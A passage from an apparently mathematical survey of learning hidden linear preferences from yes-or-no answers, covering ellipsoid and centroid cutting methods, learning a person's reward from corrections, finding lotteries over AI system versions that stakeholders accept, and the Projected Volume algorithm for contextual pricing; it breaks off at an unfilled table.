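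The exact volume factor lowers the last figure only to 920. Lobel and colleagues note that the enclosing step adds back most of the volume that the cut removed, so an ellipsoid method needs about d steps to remove a fixed share of the volume. In ten dimensions, each cut removes half of the ellipsoid's volume, and the enclosing step adds back 45 of those 50 percentage points.

In return, each update takes only about d² operations, and the learner can forget all past answers because it uses only the centre and the matrix (65 numbers when d is ten). If a person has to answer the questions, ellipsoids are usually a poor choice, since answering a thousand questions takes far longer than a few million arithmetic operations. They make more sense when answers take little effort to get, d is large, or a simple proof is important.

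### Learning a person's reward from corrections

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses the ellipsoid method to learn what a person cares about from corrections. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. The learner is an AI system that acts for a human in a series of tasks. The human's reward in each task is the sum of θ, which stays the same in every task, and a known reward R for that task. For a self-driving car, θ might include courtesy towards pedestrians, while R could be, for instance, a reward for parking the car.

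In every round, an adversary may choose the task. The learner proposes a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The human uses θ + R to compare the policy's value with that of the best policy. If the shortfall is below ε, the round ends. Otherwise the round counts as a mistake, and the human demonstrates the best policy. The human never has to state the size of the shortfall.

A vector x describes each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later time counting for less. The policy's value is then the dot product (θ + R)·x. Amin and colleagues normalise by fixing one state's reward at zero, which leaves one weight for each other state. They assume every weight lies between −1 and 1 and prove that the learner makes at most O(d² log(d/ε)) mistakes.

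1. The learner proposes the policy x that would be best if θ were the ellipsoid's centre c. So if x* is the human's policy, (c + R)·(x* − x) is at most 0.
2. After a mistake, (θ + R)·(x* − x) is more than ε. Subtracting the two inequalities cancels R and gives (θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε. The demonstration therefore works like a yes to a question with direction u = x* − x and threshold u·c, and the learner cuts the ellipsoid through its centre.
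3. The true θ lies well inside the half that remains. For any vector θ′ that the cut removes, u·θ exceeds u·θ′ by more than ε. The absolute values of the entries of u add up to at most 2, so θ′ must differ from θ by more than ε/2 in at least one weight. No cut can therefore remove the small cube of vectors within ε/2 of θ in every weight. Even if θ sits at a corner of the original cube, the part of the small cube inside it contains a ball of radius ε/4.
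4. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, and the last one must still contain the ball of radius ε/4. The volume can therefore shrink by at most a factor of (4√d/ε)^d. Each mistake shrinks it by at least e^(−1/(2(d+1))), so there are at most 2d(d+1)·ln(4√d/ε) mistakes.

For ten weights and ε = 0.01, the limit is 1,571 mistakes. The same argument works with the centroid of K in place of the ellipsoid's centre, and the limit is then d·ln(4/ε)/0.4587, or 130 mistakes. Amin and colleagues prove that an adversary can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d·log(1/ε), so the factor of d² comes from using ellipsoids, not from the problem itself. Step 3 depends on the human reporting every mistake, which ensures that the learner cuts only when θ is at a safe distance from the plane. A seller who learns only whether a product sold has no guarantee of that distance.

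The bound limits mistakes but does not guarantee that the learner will find θ. If the same task came up every day, one demonstration would be enough for the learner to do it well, and it would discover little else about the human. But if the learner can design the tasks, it can find every weight by binary search. In each state, it offers a choice between staying there and moving to the state whose reward is zero, using R to set the threshold. One demonstration answers a question about every weight at once, so seven demonstrations determine all the weights to within 0.01, however many there are.

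Because demonstrating a complete policy is demanding, Amin and colleagues also study a human who shows a single course of action, starting from the state where the learner went wrong. Chance affects each demonstration, so the learner averages a batch of them before each cut. This raises the bound to roughly d²/ε². Belogolovsky and colleagues extend the method to rewards that depend on context, such as a patient's age and weight. With p context attributes and k state features, there are pk hidden weights, and the bound grows with p²k². Their batch version also works when experts' weights differ slightly from one another.

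### Later improvements

Later work mostly studies a related problem in which the learner sees the agent's choice in every round and is judged by its total loss instead of its number of mistakes. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a map service that recommends a route and sees which one the driver takes. The learner again cuts in the direction x* − x. The paper shows that a learner who enlarges K by 1/T on all sides and uses the centroid of the result has regret O(d log T) over T rounds. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) achieves the same rate with computation per round that does not depend on T.

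Under both bounds, the total loss can keep growing slowly forever. Gollapudi and colleagues also found a bound that does not depend on T, but it is exponential in d. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026) lowered this to O(d), using a method whose computation grows like T to a power proportional to d. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) then achieved O(d) with about d² operations per round, plus those needed to find the best option for the current estimate. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the paper's main result from a single prompt.

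Their algorithm keeps an estimate of θ and a matrix, much as the ellipsoid method does, but no candidate set. After each choice, it first updates the matrix so that steps in the direction x* − x become shorter. It then moves the estimate in that direction, using the new matrix to tilt the step towards directions it has explored less. Because it never discards vectors, it doesn't have to enclose the remaining ones.

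The best possible rate is √d. No learner can do better when each weight is 1/√d or −1/√d at random and each of d rounds offers a choice between more and less of a different attribute. The learner can only guess, so it is wrong half the time and loses 2/√d for each mistake, or √d in total on average. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, matched this rate with a randomised method, but with a constant of about two million and no polynomial limit on the running time. A month later, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, proved that a deterministic, polynomial-time method keeps the total loss below 13√d, however many rounds there are. Their method modifies the algorithm of Cai and colleagues by undoing a matrix update once the estimate has moved far enough from where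 the update was made.

The older mistake bound is still better when ε is small. Gupta and colleagues assume that θ has length at most 1. Allowing a length of √d, as Amin and colleagues do, raises the limit on the total loss to 13d, so at most 13d/ε rounds can lose more than ε. For ten weights and ε = 0.01, that allows 13,000 mistakes, compared with 1,571 for the ellipsoid method. At ε = 0.5, the newer bound is better, with 260 mistakes compared with 710.

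The agent in these models doesn't have to choose perfectly. Cai and colleagues note that their analysis only requires the agent's choice to be at least as good, by the agent's own standard, as the learner's recommendation. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) points out that if the choice is worse, the halfspace the learner infers can exclude the true θ. A learner that discards everything outside that halfspace then cannot recover θ.

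## How many questions are needed in higher dimensions

A learner who chooses the direction and threshold of each question can find the weights one at a time by binary search. If every answer is correct, this takes about d·log₂(1/ε) questions for d weights and precision ε, and no other method can do much better. A learner who only needs to make a decision, such as choosing something that a whole group accepts, can often stop before learning everyone's weights.

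### The counting bound

Suppose each of the d weights lies between 0 and 1, so K starts as a unit cube, and the learner wants to confine each weight to an interval of length ε. The cube holds (1/ε)^d cells of side ε. A yes-or-no answer is guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining cells, so the learner needs at least d·log₂(1/ε) answers. For ten weights and ε = 0.01, there are 100^10 cells and the bound is 66.4, so the learner needs at least 67 questions.

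The same bound holds even if the learner ignores the borders of these cells. There are at most 2^n sequences of n answers, and each leads to one final estimate. An estimate is within ε/2 of θ in every weight only if θ lies in the cube of side ε centered on that estimate. The cubes around all the estimates must cover the whole unit cube, or the learner would fail for some θ. Their total volume is at most 2^n·ε^d, so 2^n·ε^d must be at least 1, which means n ≥ d·log₂(1/ε).

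The argument applies to any question, such as whether the third weight exceeds the square of the fifth, as long as the answer is yes or no. The AI system that designed its own tasks needed only seven demonstrations to find all the weights, but each demonstration answered a question about every weight, so seven demonstrations gave 70 answers for ten weights.

### One weight at a time

The learner can reach the bound, or nearly reach it, by finding one weight at a time. It asks about the first weight alone, with u = (1, 0, ..., 0), and halves that weight's interval until the interval is short enough. It then does the same for each of the other weights. For ε = 0.01, each weight takes seven questions, because 1/128 is the first power of one half below 0.01. Ten weights take 70 questions, three more than the bound. The difference comes from rounding 6.64 up to 7 for each weight, and it disappears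 when 1/ε is a power of two.

This plan also avoids the long, thin candidate sets that make volume a poor measure of precision. K remains a box, and after 70 answers every side has length 1/128.

Small errors in the weights can still add up in a mix. If each weight is off by 0.005, the value of a mix whose direction has length 1 can be off by √10 times that, or about 0.016. Keeping the error below 0.01 for every such mix takes eight questions per weight, or 80 in total. The covering argument, with balls of radius 0.01 instead of cubes, gives a lower bound of 66 questions. For large d, the plan uses roughly one more question per weight than this bound, apart from rounding.

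A similar bound holds when the learner asks which of two options the agent prefers. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent answer that the two are equally good. There are then up to 3^n sequences of n answers, so each answer carries at most 1.58 bits. The number of questions must still grow at least in proportion to d·log(1/ε). The best method the paper cites, by Ge and colleagues, needs O(d log(d/ε)) questions, which exceeds the lower bound by at most a factor logarithmic in d.

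### Recovering an agent's rule for accepting lotteries

With prices, the learner sets the threshold directly. In the lottery model of Choo and colleagues, the agent compares the lottery's expected utility with a private threshold, and the learner chooses only the direction, a list of probabilities x₁, ..., x_m for the m options. Their procedure, LearnHyperplane, therefore varies these probabilities until the agent's answer changes.

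1. Offer each option for certain. If the agent accepts all of them, she accepts every lottery, and if she rejects all of them, she rejects every lottery. In both cases the procedure ends here.
2. Pick one rejected option, set its utility to 0 and set the bar to 1. Mix this option with each accepted option in turn and search for the turning point α, the smallest probability of the accepted option at which the agent accepts the mixture. The accepted option's utility is 1/α.
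3. Mix every other rejected option with an accepted option whose turning point was below 1. If that accepted option has utility c and the new turning point is α, the rejected option's utility v satisfies αc + (1−α)v = 1, so v = (1−αc)/(1−α).

Suppose an agent has utilities 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 for three options and a bar of 0.6. She accepts the first two options and rejects the third. A mixture of the third and the first becomes acceptable when the first has probability 0.5, since 0.5·1.0 + 0.5·0.2 = 0.6. A mixture of the third and the second becomes acceptable only when the second has probability 1, because the second option on its own just reaches the bar. These turning points give recovered utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the rule 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Her original rule was x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.2x₃ ≥ 0.6. The two rules are equivalent because the probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃ add up to 1, so we can subtract 0.2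 from every utility and from the bar, then divide by 0.4 to get the recovered rule.

If there were a fourth option with utility 0.4, she would reject it, and the learner would mix it with the first option. The turning point would be 1/3, which gives a utility of (1 − 2/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 0.5. Mixing it with the second option would reveal nothing, because she accepts a mixture of the second option and a rejected one only when the second option has probability 1.

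Halving an interval never ends at an exact number, so Choo and colleagues assume that all utilities and the bar are multiples of ε. Every turning point is then a fraction with a denominator of at most 1/ε, and any two different fractions of this kind are at least ε² apart. Once the search narrows the turning point to an interval of length ε²/2, only one such fraction fits. The procedure asks about m single options and then runs at most m−1 searches, for a total of O(m log(1/ε)) questions. For ε = 0.1, each search takes eight questions, so the agent with three options answers 3 + 2·8 = 19 questions.

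An exact learner needs some assumption of this kind. Suppose one agent accepts a lottery if the first option's probability is at least t, and another accepts if it is at most t. Only one lottery satisfies both. If t can be any real number, no procedure finds that lottery in finitely many questions for every t, because there are more real numbers than finite sequences of answers. The assumption is mild in practice, since rounding an agent's utilities and bar by at most ε can change her answer only for lotteries within 2ε of the bar.

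Teh and Goldberg (2026) prove in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* that O(m log(1/ε)) questions per agent is the best possible rate. They fix the utilities of two options at 0 and 1 and let the other utilities and the bar vary over the multiples of ε. For ten options and ε = 1/32, this gives 31·33⁸ agents with different rules, so any procedure needs at least 46 questions for some of them. LearnHyperplane uses up to 109. Most of the difference comes from narrowing each turning point to a scale of ε² instead of ε.

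### Where counting sets the bound too low

Suppose there are 100 options, and an agent either rejects every lottery or accepts only the lottery that gives one particular option for certain. Seven bits are enough to distinguish these 101 possibilities, but each refusal rules out at most one of them, so the learner may need 100 questions. Choo and colleagues use this example to prove that even for a single agent, the number of questions must grow in proportion to m, the number of options.

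*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies when a learner can come close to the log₂ N questions that N candidates require. The learner always asks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, but sometimes no question splits them evenly. An even split is guaranteed if the questions include a sequence in which every candidate implies a no to the first question, every candidate implies a yes to the last, and each step changes the answer for only one candidate. Half of the candidates must then imply a yes to some question in between. Nowak's theorem then shows that the learner needs at most about 1.71·log₂ N questions.

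Mixing a rejected option with an accepted one creates such a path, so LearnHyperplane can search by halving as soon as it has one option of each kind. In the example with 100 options, the learner has many rejected options but can't find an accepted one.

### Finding a lottery that everyone accepts

Choo and colleagues study decisions that need unanimous approval, such as the release of an AI system. The options are versions of the system, a lottery sends each request to a randomly chosen version, and each of n stakeholders has her own standard for approving a lottery. The learner could recover every stakeholder's rule and then use linear programming to look for a lottery they would all approve. With 1,000 stakeholders, ten options and ε = 1/32, this could take 109,000 questions.

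The deterministic method picks a lottery that satisfies all the rules learned so far and offers it to the remaining agents one by one. It learns an agent's rule only if she refuses, and then it picks a new lottery and starts another round of offers.

Suppose the agent from the earlier example shares the decision with two others. The second agent has utilities 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5, with a bar of 0.7, and the third has utilities 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, with a bar of 0.3. Whenever several lotteries are possible, the method gives the first option as much probability as it can, and then the second option.

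| Lottery offered | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | accepts | refuses, so the method learns her rule | not asked |
| (0.375, 0.625, 0) | accepts | rule already known | refuses, so the method learns her rule |
| (0.297, 0.578, 0.125) | accepts | rule already known | rule already known |

The last lottery (rounded here) satisfies everyone, although the learner never identifies the first agent's rule. With ε = 0.1, the process takes 43 questions, compared with 57 for recovering all three rules.

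The number of questions saved depends on how many agents refuse. If the method has to learn five rules among 1,000 agents, it asks at most 6,545 questions in the setting with ten options. In the worst case, it learns every rule and makes about n²/2 offers, so the bound is O(n² + nm log(1/ε)). For 1,000 agents, that means 500,500 offers alone, far more than the number of questions needed to question everyone fully at the start. A good guess about who will refuse reduces the number of rounds, because the method can approach those agents first.

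Choo and colleagues also give a randomised method, which works because only a few agents determine the outcome. If some lottery satisfies everyone, the rules of at most m−1 agents fix the lottery that the method ends up with. If none does, the rules of some group of at most m agents already conflict. The learner doesn't know who these agents are, so it draws a random sample of 16(m−1)² agents, learns their rules, picks a lottery that satisfies them and offers it to everyone. It then doubles the weight of each agent who refused, which makes her more likely to enter the next sample. At least one of the few agents who determine the outcome refuses each failed offer, so their weights grow quickly until the sample includes them.

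The method takes an expected O(m log n) rounds and learns at most about m³ log n rules. It asks O(nm log n + min(n, m³ log n)·m log(1/ε)) questions on average. This is an advantage only when agents greatly outnumber options. The sample size is 64 with three options and 1,296 with ten, so with ten options a learner facing 1,000 agents would question all of them in the first round.

A method that is always correct must question every agent before it approves a lottery, because an agent it never asked might reject every lottery. Greater precision also requires more questions. Suppose m agents each want a different option to have at least a certain probability, and these minimum probabilities add up to 1. Then only one lottery is acceptable to all of them. For ten options and ε = 1/32, there are about 20 million ways to choose the minimums, so finding the lottery takes at least 25 questions.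 When n is at least m and m is small compared with 1/ε, the combined lower bound is proportional to (n−m) + (m−1)·log(1/ε). Both methods exceed this bound mainly because they return to the same agents with new offers, and nobody has shown how much of that repetition is necessary.

### When no lottery satisfies everyone

Requirements can conflict. In an example from Teh and Goldberg, a cautious version of a chatbot gives harmful replies to 0.1 percent of risky prompts and refuses 15 percent of harmless requests. For a permissive version, the rates are 0.9 and 3 percent. If a regulator allows harmful replies to at most 0.3 percent of risky prompts, at least 75 percent of conversations must go to the cautious version. But a customer who tolerates refusals of at most 10 percent of harmless requests would accept sending no more than 58 percent of conversations to that version.

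The learner could then look for the lottery that the fewest agents reject. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, show that this is computationally hard even for a learner who knows every agent's rule. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the best lottery in general. Counting rejections also ignores how far a lottery misses an agent's limit. Sending every conversation to the cautious version misses the customer's limit by five percentage points and sending 75 percent misses it by two, but each counts as one rejection.

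In *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Teh and Goldberg minimise the size of the violations instead. The raw shortfall from the bar is not a usable measure because it can differ between agents who accept the same lotteries. For example, with two options, an agent with utilities (1, 0) and a bar of 0.5 accepts the same lotteries as an agent with utilities (1, 0.5) and a bar of 0.75, but the first agent's shortfall is always twice as large. They therefore subtract the average utility from the utilities and the bar, then divide them all by the length of the resulting utility vector. The shortfall then equals the distance from the lottery to the agent's acceptance boundary, which is the same for both agents. Once the learner knows the boundaries, minimising the average distance is a convex problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

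Accept-or-reject answers determine this distance for most agents, except when all the options an agent accepts lie exactly at her bar and she rejects at least two others. For example, suppose the bar is 1 and two agents have utilities (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5). Both accept only getting the first option for certain, so no number of questions can tell them apart. But choosing the second option violates the first agent's requirement by 0.71 and the second agent's by 1.41.

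Such agents may be more common than the condition suggests. Choo and colleagues point out that stakeholders often judge a proposal against the system already in use. A stakeholder who prefers this system to every alternative, and accepts nothing worse, has a bar exactly at the utility of her favourite option.

For these agents, Teh and Goldberg assume the largest violation that fits the answers, which is the distance to the nearest lottery that the agent accepts. If a tenth of the agents are of this kind, the average violation is at most 0.14 above the minimum. No method can guarantee an expected excess below 0.006, even with unlimited questions. A better method or a stronger lower bound could narrow the gap between these figures.

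Giving up unanimity also removes the need to ask every agent. If the learner picks agents at random, the number of questions needed for a given accuracy does not depend on n, provided that the answers determine the boundaries. In a simulation with 1,000 agents in five conflicting groups, ten options and a budget of 3,200 questions, the learner did best by asking 80 agents 40 questions each. This brought the violation measure, here the root mean square, to 0.006 above the minimum. The measure was 0.038 above the minimum when the learner learned five agents exactly, and about 0.037 above when it asked 320 agents ten questions each. The best division depends on the population, and with less extreme bars, asking 320 agents worked as well as asking 80.

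The random choice is essential. In their work on counting refusals, Teh and Goldberg prove that with three or more options, a deterministic method that questions only K of the n agents can produce n−K more refusals than necessary. A developer who always consults the same large customers therefore has no guarantee about how many others will refuse.

### How much rests on linear utility

All these bounds assume that the agent's value is linear in a manageable number of unknowns. Zilberstein and colleagues assume only that utility is monotone, meaning that more of an attribute never makes an outcome worse. An outcome in their model is a list of d non-negative amounts, scaled to length 1. They prove that finding the outcome with the highest total utility for two agents can require a number of bits that grows exponentially with d.

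The proof uses outcomes that contain equal amounts of half the attributes and none of the others. With ten attributes there are 252 such outcomes. Since they all have length 1, no outcome has at least as much of every attribute as another. Monotonicity therefore allows an agent to like any subset of them, and learning the whole subset takes at least 252 yes-or-no answers. With 20 attributes it takes at least 184,756, whereas the counting bound for 20 linear weights at ε = 0.01 is 133.

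A single agent could make the choice easy by naming an outcome she likes. With two agents, the learner has to find an outcome that both like. This is as hard as the set disjointness problem, in which two people each hold a list and want to know whether the lists share an item. By a standard theorem, they must exchange a number of bits proportional to the number of possible items, even if they are allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

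The proof uses extreme utility functions. Among the outcomes of length 1, each function equals 1 at a few isolated points and 0 everywhere else, and the learner has to find an exact maximum. The theorem doesn't establish how many questions smoother utilities require. Some useful models fall between the two extremes, such as the car-rental problem of Boutilier and colleagues, which has 435 unknown numbers. If each number could be anything from 0 to 1, confining all of them to intervals of length 0.01 would take at least 2,891 questions. That is too many to ask a customer, but a learner who only has to recommend a car can stop once the remaining uncertainty no longer affects the choice.

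Linearity is sometimes exact for lotteries. If a stakeholder's requirement concerns an average, such as the rate of harmful replies, then the rate for a mixture of versions is the weighted average of their individual rates. This doesn't determine how she values each version, so the learner has a separate unknown for each. A system with ten features that can each be on or off has 1,024 versions, and in the worst case she has to judge every one.

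## When someone else decides what each question is about

A learner that chooses its own questions can find the weights one at a time, but a seller usually has to price whatever comes in next. On Airbnb, every night in every home has its own mix of location, amenities and date, and the platform offers hosts a service that sets their prices. *Feature-Based Dynamic Pricing* (Cohen, Lobel and Paes Leme, 2020) mentions this service as a possible use for methods that learn from past sales when the seller controls only the price.

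### The game against an adversary

Lobel and colleagues describe contextual search as a game. An adversary picks the hidden vector θ, which has length at most 1, and then chooses a direction u of length 1 in each round. The learner chooses only the threshold x, and it makes a mistake if x is more than ε away from u·θ. Its regret is the total number of mistakes, however long the game lasts. A limit on regret that holds for the worst sequence of directions also holds for real customers, who don't try to confuse the seller.

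The learner can't set aside an initial period for learning θ. Cohen and colleagues point out that some attributes may not turn up until late, and others may always turn up together. If every box contains as much coffee as tea, the seller learns the sum of the two weights but not the weights themselves. The sum is enough to price these boxes, but not a box with a different mix, which the seller still has to price as soon as it arrives.

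The game has only one θ, so it treats all customers as one buyer. Suppose instead that some customers value a kilo of coffee at 0.7 and others at 0.3. A customer from the first group accepts a price of 0.5, another from that group refuses 0.75, and then one from the second group refuses 0.625. The remaining interval, from 0.5 to 0.625, contains neither value. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Heterogeneous Buyers* (Lykouris, Nietert and colleagues, 2025) proves that with such a mixed population, the revenue a seller loses must in the worst case grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds.

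### Mistakes that the learner never sees

A sale doesn't show how far the price was from the buyer's limit, so the seller never finds out which prices were mistakes. This makes the problem much harder than the repeated tasks of Amin and colleagues, where the human reported every mistake. Lobel and colleagues note that a seller who was told about each mistake could halve the candidate set K each time and make O(d log(1/ε)) mistakes. The perceptron, a classic method for learning a dividing plane, also relies on being told, because it changes its estimate only after a mistake. A seller who cuts K after every answer will sometimes cut very close to θ, and the volume of K can then shrink toward zero while K stays wide in some direction.

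Some mistakes are unavoidable. The unit ball contains a cube with sides of length 1/√d. If θ lies in this cube and the adversary asks about each weight in turn, the learner faces d separate binary searches. With ten weights and ε = 0.01, each side is 0.316 long. Whatever the learner guesses, the interval on one side of the guess is at least 0.158 long. The adversary can place the weight on that side, more than 0.01 from the guess, which leaves an interval of at least 0.148. Three more rounds leave 0.064, 0.022 and 0.001. The adversary can therefore force four mistakes per weight, or 40 in total.

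In general, this argument gives a lower bound of order d log(1/(ε√d)). Knowing all the directions in advance wouldn't help the learner, because an answer about one weight gives no information about the others.

### Why centroid cuts are not enough

Lobel and colleagues show that always cutting through the centroid can lead to on the order of d² log(1/(ε√d)) mistakes, about d times the lower bound, even though each cut removes at least 36.8 percent of the volume whatever its direction.

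The thin rectangle, 1 long and 0.01 high, shows how this can happen. A horizontal cut halves its area but leaves its length at 1. A cut along the diagonal is even less useful, because the remaining triangle is still 1 long and 0.01 high.

The triangle is also a worse starting point for later questions. Suppose its long side spans tea weights from 0 to 1, its short side spans the possible coffee weights, and it narrows to a point where the tea weight is 1. The adversary asks about tea. The centroid is a third of the way along the tea range, so the learner offers tea at 1/3, and the buyer accepts. This removes 5/9 of the area but only a third of the tea range. The rest of the reduction comes from the coffee weight, which the learner already knew well enough. The remaining triangle has the same proportions, so the next acceptance also removes only a third of the tea range. Narrowing the tea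 weight to a range of 0.01 takes 12 questions, compared with 7 for binary search.

The adversary can build longer versions of this trap as the number of dimensions grows. The construction starts with a cube in which every weight lies between 0 and 1, and proceeds in stages. At the start of stage k, the possible values of the first k weights form a pointed body like the triangle, with k−1 sides shorter than ε and one long side. (When k is 1, this body is an interval.) The other weights can still lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

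1. The adversary asks about the long side over and over, and the answer is always yes. The centroid is 1/(k+1) of the way from the base to the tip, so each answer leaves a copy of the pointed body with all k sides multiplied by k/(k+1). Since θ lies close to the tip, all but the last few guesses are mistakes.
2. Once the long side is shorter than ε, the adversary asks about a mix of one new weight and the k thin ones, with much larger coefficients for the thin ones. The answer is no. As in the rectangle, the cut runs diagonally, and the new weight becomes the long side of a pointed body with k+1 sides.
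3. If k is at least 2, the diagonal cut also leaves a slab underneath the pointed body. The adversary asks about the new weight until the answers have removed the slab. The new side is then still at least 1/4 long, and the next stage begins.

The table shows the effect of the first step if the long side starts at 1 and has to shrink to 0.01.

| Weights in the pointed body | Long side removed per answer | Volume removed per answer | Answers needed |
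|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 7 |
| 2 | 33% | 56% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 58% | 17 |
| 10 | 9% | 61% | 49 |

Every answer removes at least half of the volume, but the number of answers grows roughly in proportion to k. Adding up all the stages gives on the order of d² log(1/ε) mistakes. The cube has to fit inside the unit ball, so its sides must be 1/√d long instead of 1, which changes log(1/ε) to log(1/(ε√d)).

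Methods that don't use the centroid share this weakness. Lobel and colleagues note that exact halving has it, and so does Vaidya's algorithm, a faster method that measures its progress by the volume of an ellipsoid around K.

The learner could instead ignore volume and guess the midpoint between the smallest and largest values of u·θ over K. This works well for the thin triangle, since it halves the range of tea prices every time. But with many weights, a midpoint cut can remove almost none of the volume. Cohen and colleagues prove that the regret of this strategy can grow exponentially with d. Random directions that each involve a quarter of the attributes are enough to cause this.

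### Projected Volume

Lobel and colleagues repair the centroid method with an algorithm called Projected Volume, which keeps a list of directions in which K is already thin and stops counting progress in them. K is thin in a direction if its width there is at most δ = ε²/(16d(d+1)²), which is about five billionths for ten weights and ε = 0.01. The list starts empty, and the directions on it are at right angles to one another. After the adversary names u, each round goes as follows.

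1. The learner expands K. It projects K onto the directions that are still wide, which gives a kind of shadow. It then combines every point of this shadow with every value that K allows along each thin direction. The expanded set is a box in the thin directions and has the same shadow as K in the wide ones. Lobel and colleagues call this step cylindrification.
2. The learner finds the centroid z of the expanded set and guesses x = u·z.
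3. The learner uses the answer to cut K itself, not the expanded set.
4. The learner looks for a direction at right angles to those on the list in which the width of K is now at most δ. If there is one, the learner adds it to the list and looks again.

If coffee is on the list in the triangle example, which would require the triangle to be much thinner than 0.01 in the coffee direction, the expanded set is a rectangle. Its centroid is halfway up instead of a third of the way. The learner offers tea at 1/2, either answer halves the range of tea prices, and seven questions are enough. The learner also needs seven questions, instead of 49, for a pointed body with ten weights, nine of them on the list.

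Expanding K brings back vectors that earlier answers had ruled out, as the ellipsoid method does. But Projected Volume uses the expanded set only to choose its guess, so K itself never grows.

### Why the number of mistakes is limited

The proof tracks a quantity called the potential, which is the volume of K's projection onto the wide directions. At first every direction is wide, so the potential is the volume of K. Lobel and colleagues show that each round that could contain a mistake lowers the potential by a fixed fraction, and that the potential can rise at most d times.

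If the expanded set is at most ε wide in direction u, the guess cannot be a mistake, because both z and θ lie in that set. In every other round, the answer removes at least 1/e² (13.5 percent) of the shadow, because z lies directly above the shadow's centroid and the cut therefore passes through or near it. The plane can be tilted in the thin directions, so the part of K that remains can cast a shadow slightly beyond the centroid. This overhang is at most ε/(4(d+1)²), and the shadow is at least ε/4 wide in the direction of the cut, so the overhang is at most 1/(d+1)² of the width. The lemma about cuts near the centroid allows an error of that size. A larger δ could make the overhang too large for the lemma.

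This step would fail with the centroid of K itself. The triangle's centroid is a third of the way along the range of tea prices, but the centroid of its shadow is halfway along.

The potential can rise when a direction joins the list, because the shadow then loses a dimension. If the direction of the rectangle's short side joins the list, the potential changes from an area of 0.01 to a length of 1, a hundredfold increase. In general, the rise is largest when the body is thin, and the proof limits how thin it can be.

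- Before the latest cut, every direction off the list had a width of more than δ. A centroid cut leaves at least 1/(d+1) of the width in every direction, so every such width is still at least w = δ/(d+1).
- By a theorem of John, a convex body with a width of at least w in every direction contains a ball of diameter w/d. The body is therefore at least w/d thick somewhere, measured in the direction that is about to join the list.
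- Now imagine the body as a bundle of thin rods that point in this direction, and let all the rods drop onto a flat floor. The volume stays the same, and the result is still convex. Its floor is the new shadow, and it is at least w/d tall somewhere, so it contains a cone of that height with the new shadow as its base.
- The volume of a cone is the size of its base times its height, divided by the number of dimensions. The new shadow is therefore at most d²/w times the old volume, and so the potential rises by at most a factor of d(d+1)²/δ.

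K only shrinks, so no direction leaves the list. The list can hold at most d directions, since they are all at right angles to one another. The rises together therefore multiply the potential by at most (d(d+1)²/δ)^d.

As long as some direction is wide, the shadow contains a ball whose diameter is δ divided by the shadow's dimension, so the potential is at least of order (δ/d)^(2d). The potential started at the volume of the unit ball, which is below a fixed constant in any dimension. If N is the number of rounds that could contain a mistake, the reductions multiply the potential by at most (1 − 1/e²)^N. Taking logarithms of these bounds shows that N is at most proportional to d log(d/δ). Since δ depends only on powers of ε and d, this is O(d log(d/ε)). Once all d directions are on the list, K is at most dδ wide in every direction, which is far less than ε, so the learner makes no more mistakes.

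### How close this comes to the best possible

The upper bound of order d log(d/ε) and the lower bound of order d log(1/(ε√d)) differ by at most a factor of order log d, unless ε is so large that the lower bound is close to zero. When ε is 1/d or less, the two expressions are within a factor of four of each other, so Projected Volume is optimal up to a constant factor.

The best earlier bound came from the ellipsoid method of Cohen and colleagues. An ellipsoid's widths are easy to track because they depend directly on the lengths of its axes. The learner cuts the ellipsoid through its centre only if the ellipsoid is more than ε wide in the direction of the question. Once the shortest half-axis is below ε/(20d), such a cut no longer shortens it, so no axis can become extremely short. As the volume keeps falling, the long axes must eventually shrink too. The learner therefore makes at most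 2d² ln(20(d+1)/ε) cuts, which is of order d² log(d/ε). The extra factor of d arises because each cut removes only a small share of the ellipsoid's volume.

Projected Volume takes far more computation. Finding the exact centroid is impractical, and Lobel and colleagues know of no polynomial-time method for finding a thin direction exactly. Their polynomial-time version estimates the centroid with a random walk and finds thin directions with an ellipsoid that approximates K. But their proof requires a very accurate estimate. With ten weights and ε = 0.01, the error must be about 10^-21, which would take around 10^25 steps of the walk per round. A much rougher estimate may work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

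Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates*, remove the remaining log d with a learner that never discards a vector. It starts with a uniform probability distribution over the unit ball. For each question, it chooses x so that the vectors with a value of at least x + ε/2 have the same total probability as those with a value of at most x − ε/2. It then multiplies the probability by 3/2 on the side the answer supports and by 1/2 on the other. It leaves the strip in between unchanged, so the total remains 1.

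Because of the strip, the learner can update the same way whether or not its guess was a mistake, so it doesn't need to know which occurred. If the guess was a mistake, all the vectors within ε/2 of θ lie on the supported side, so their total probability grows by half. If it wasn't, none of them lies beyond the strip on the wrong side, so their probability doesn't fall. This probability starts at (ε/4)^d or more and can't exceed 1, so the learner makes at most d·ln(4/ε)/ln 1.5 mistakes. But after T rounds, the past cuts can divide the ball into on the order of T^d regions, so the method is practical only for a few weights.

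Putting the constants from the proofs into the bounds gives these figures for ε = 0.01.

| | Order of the bound | Mistakes with 10 weights | Mistakes with 100 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
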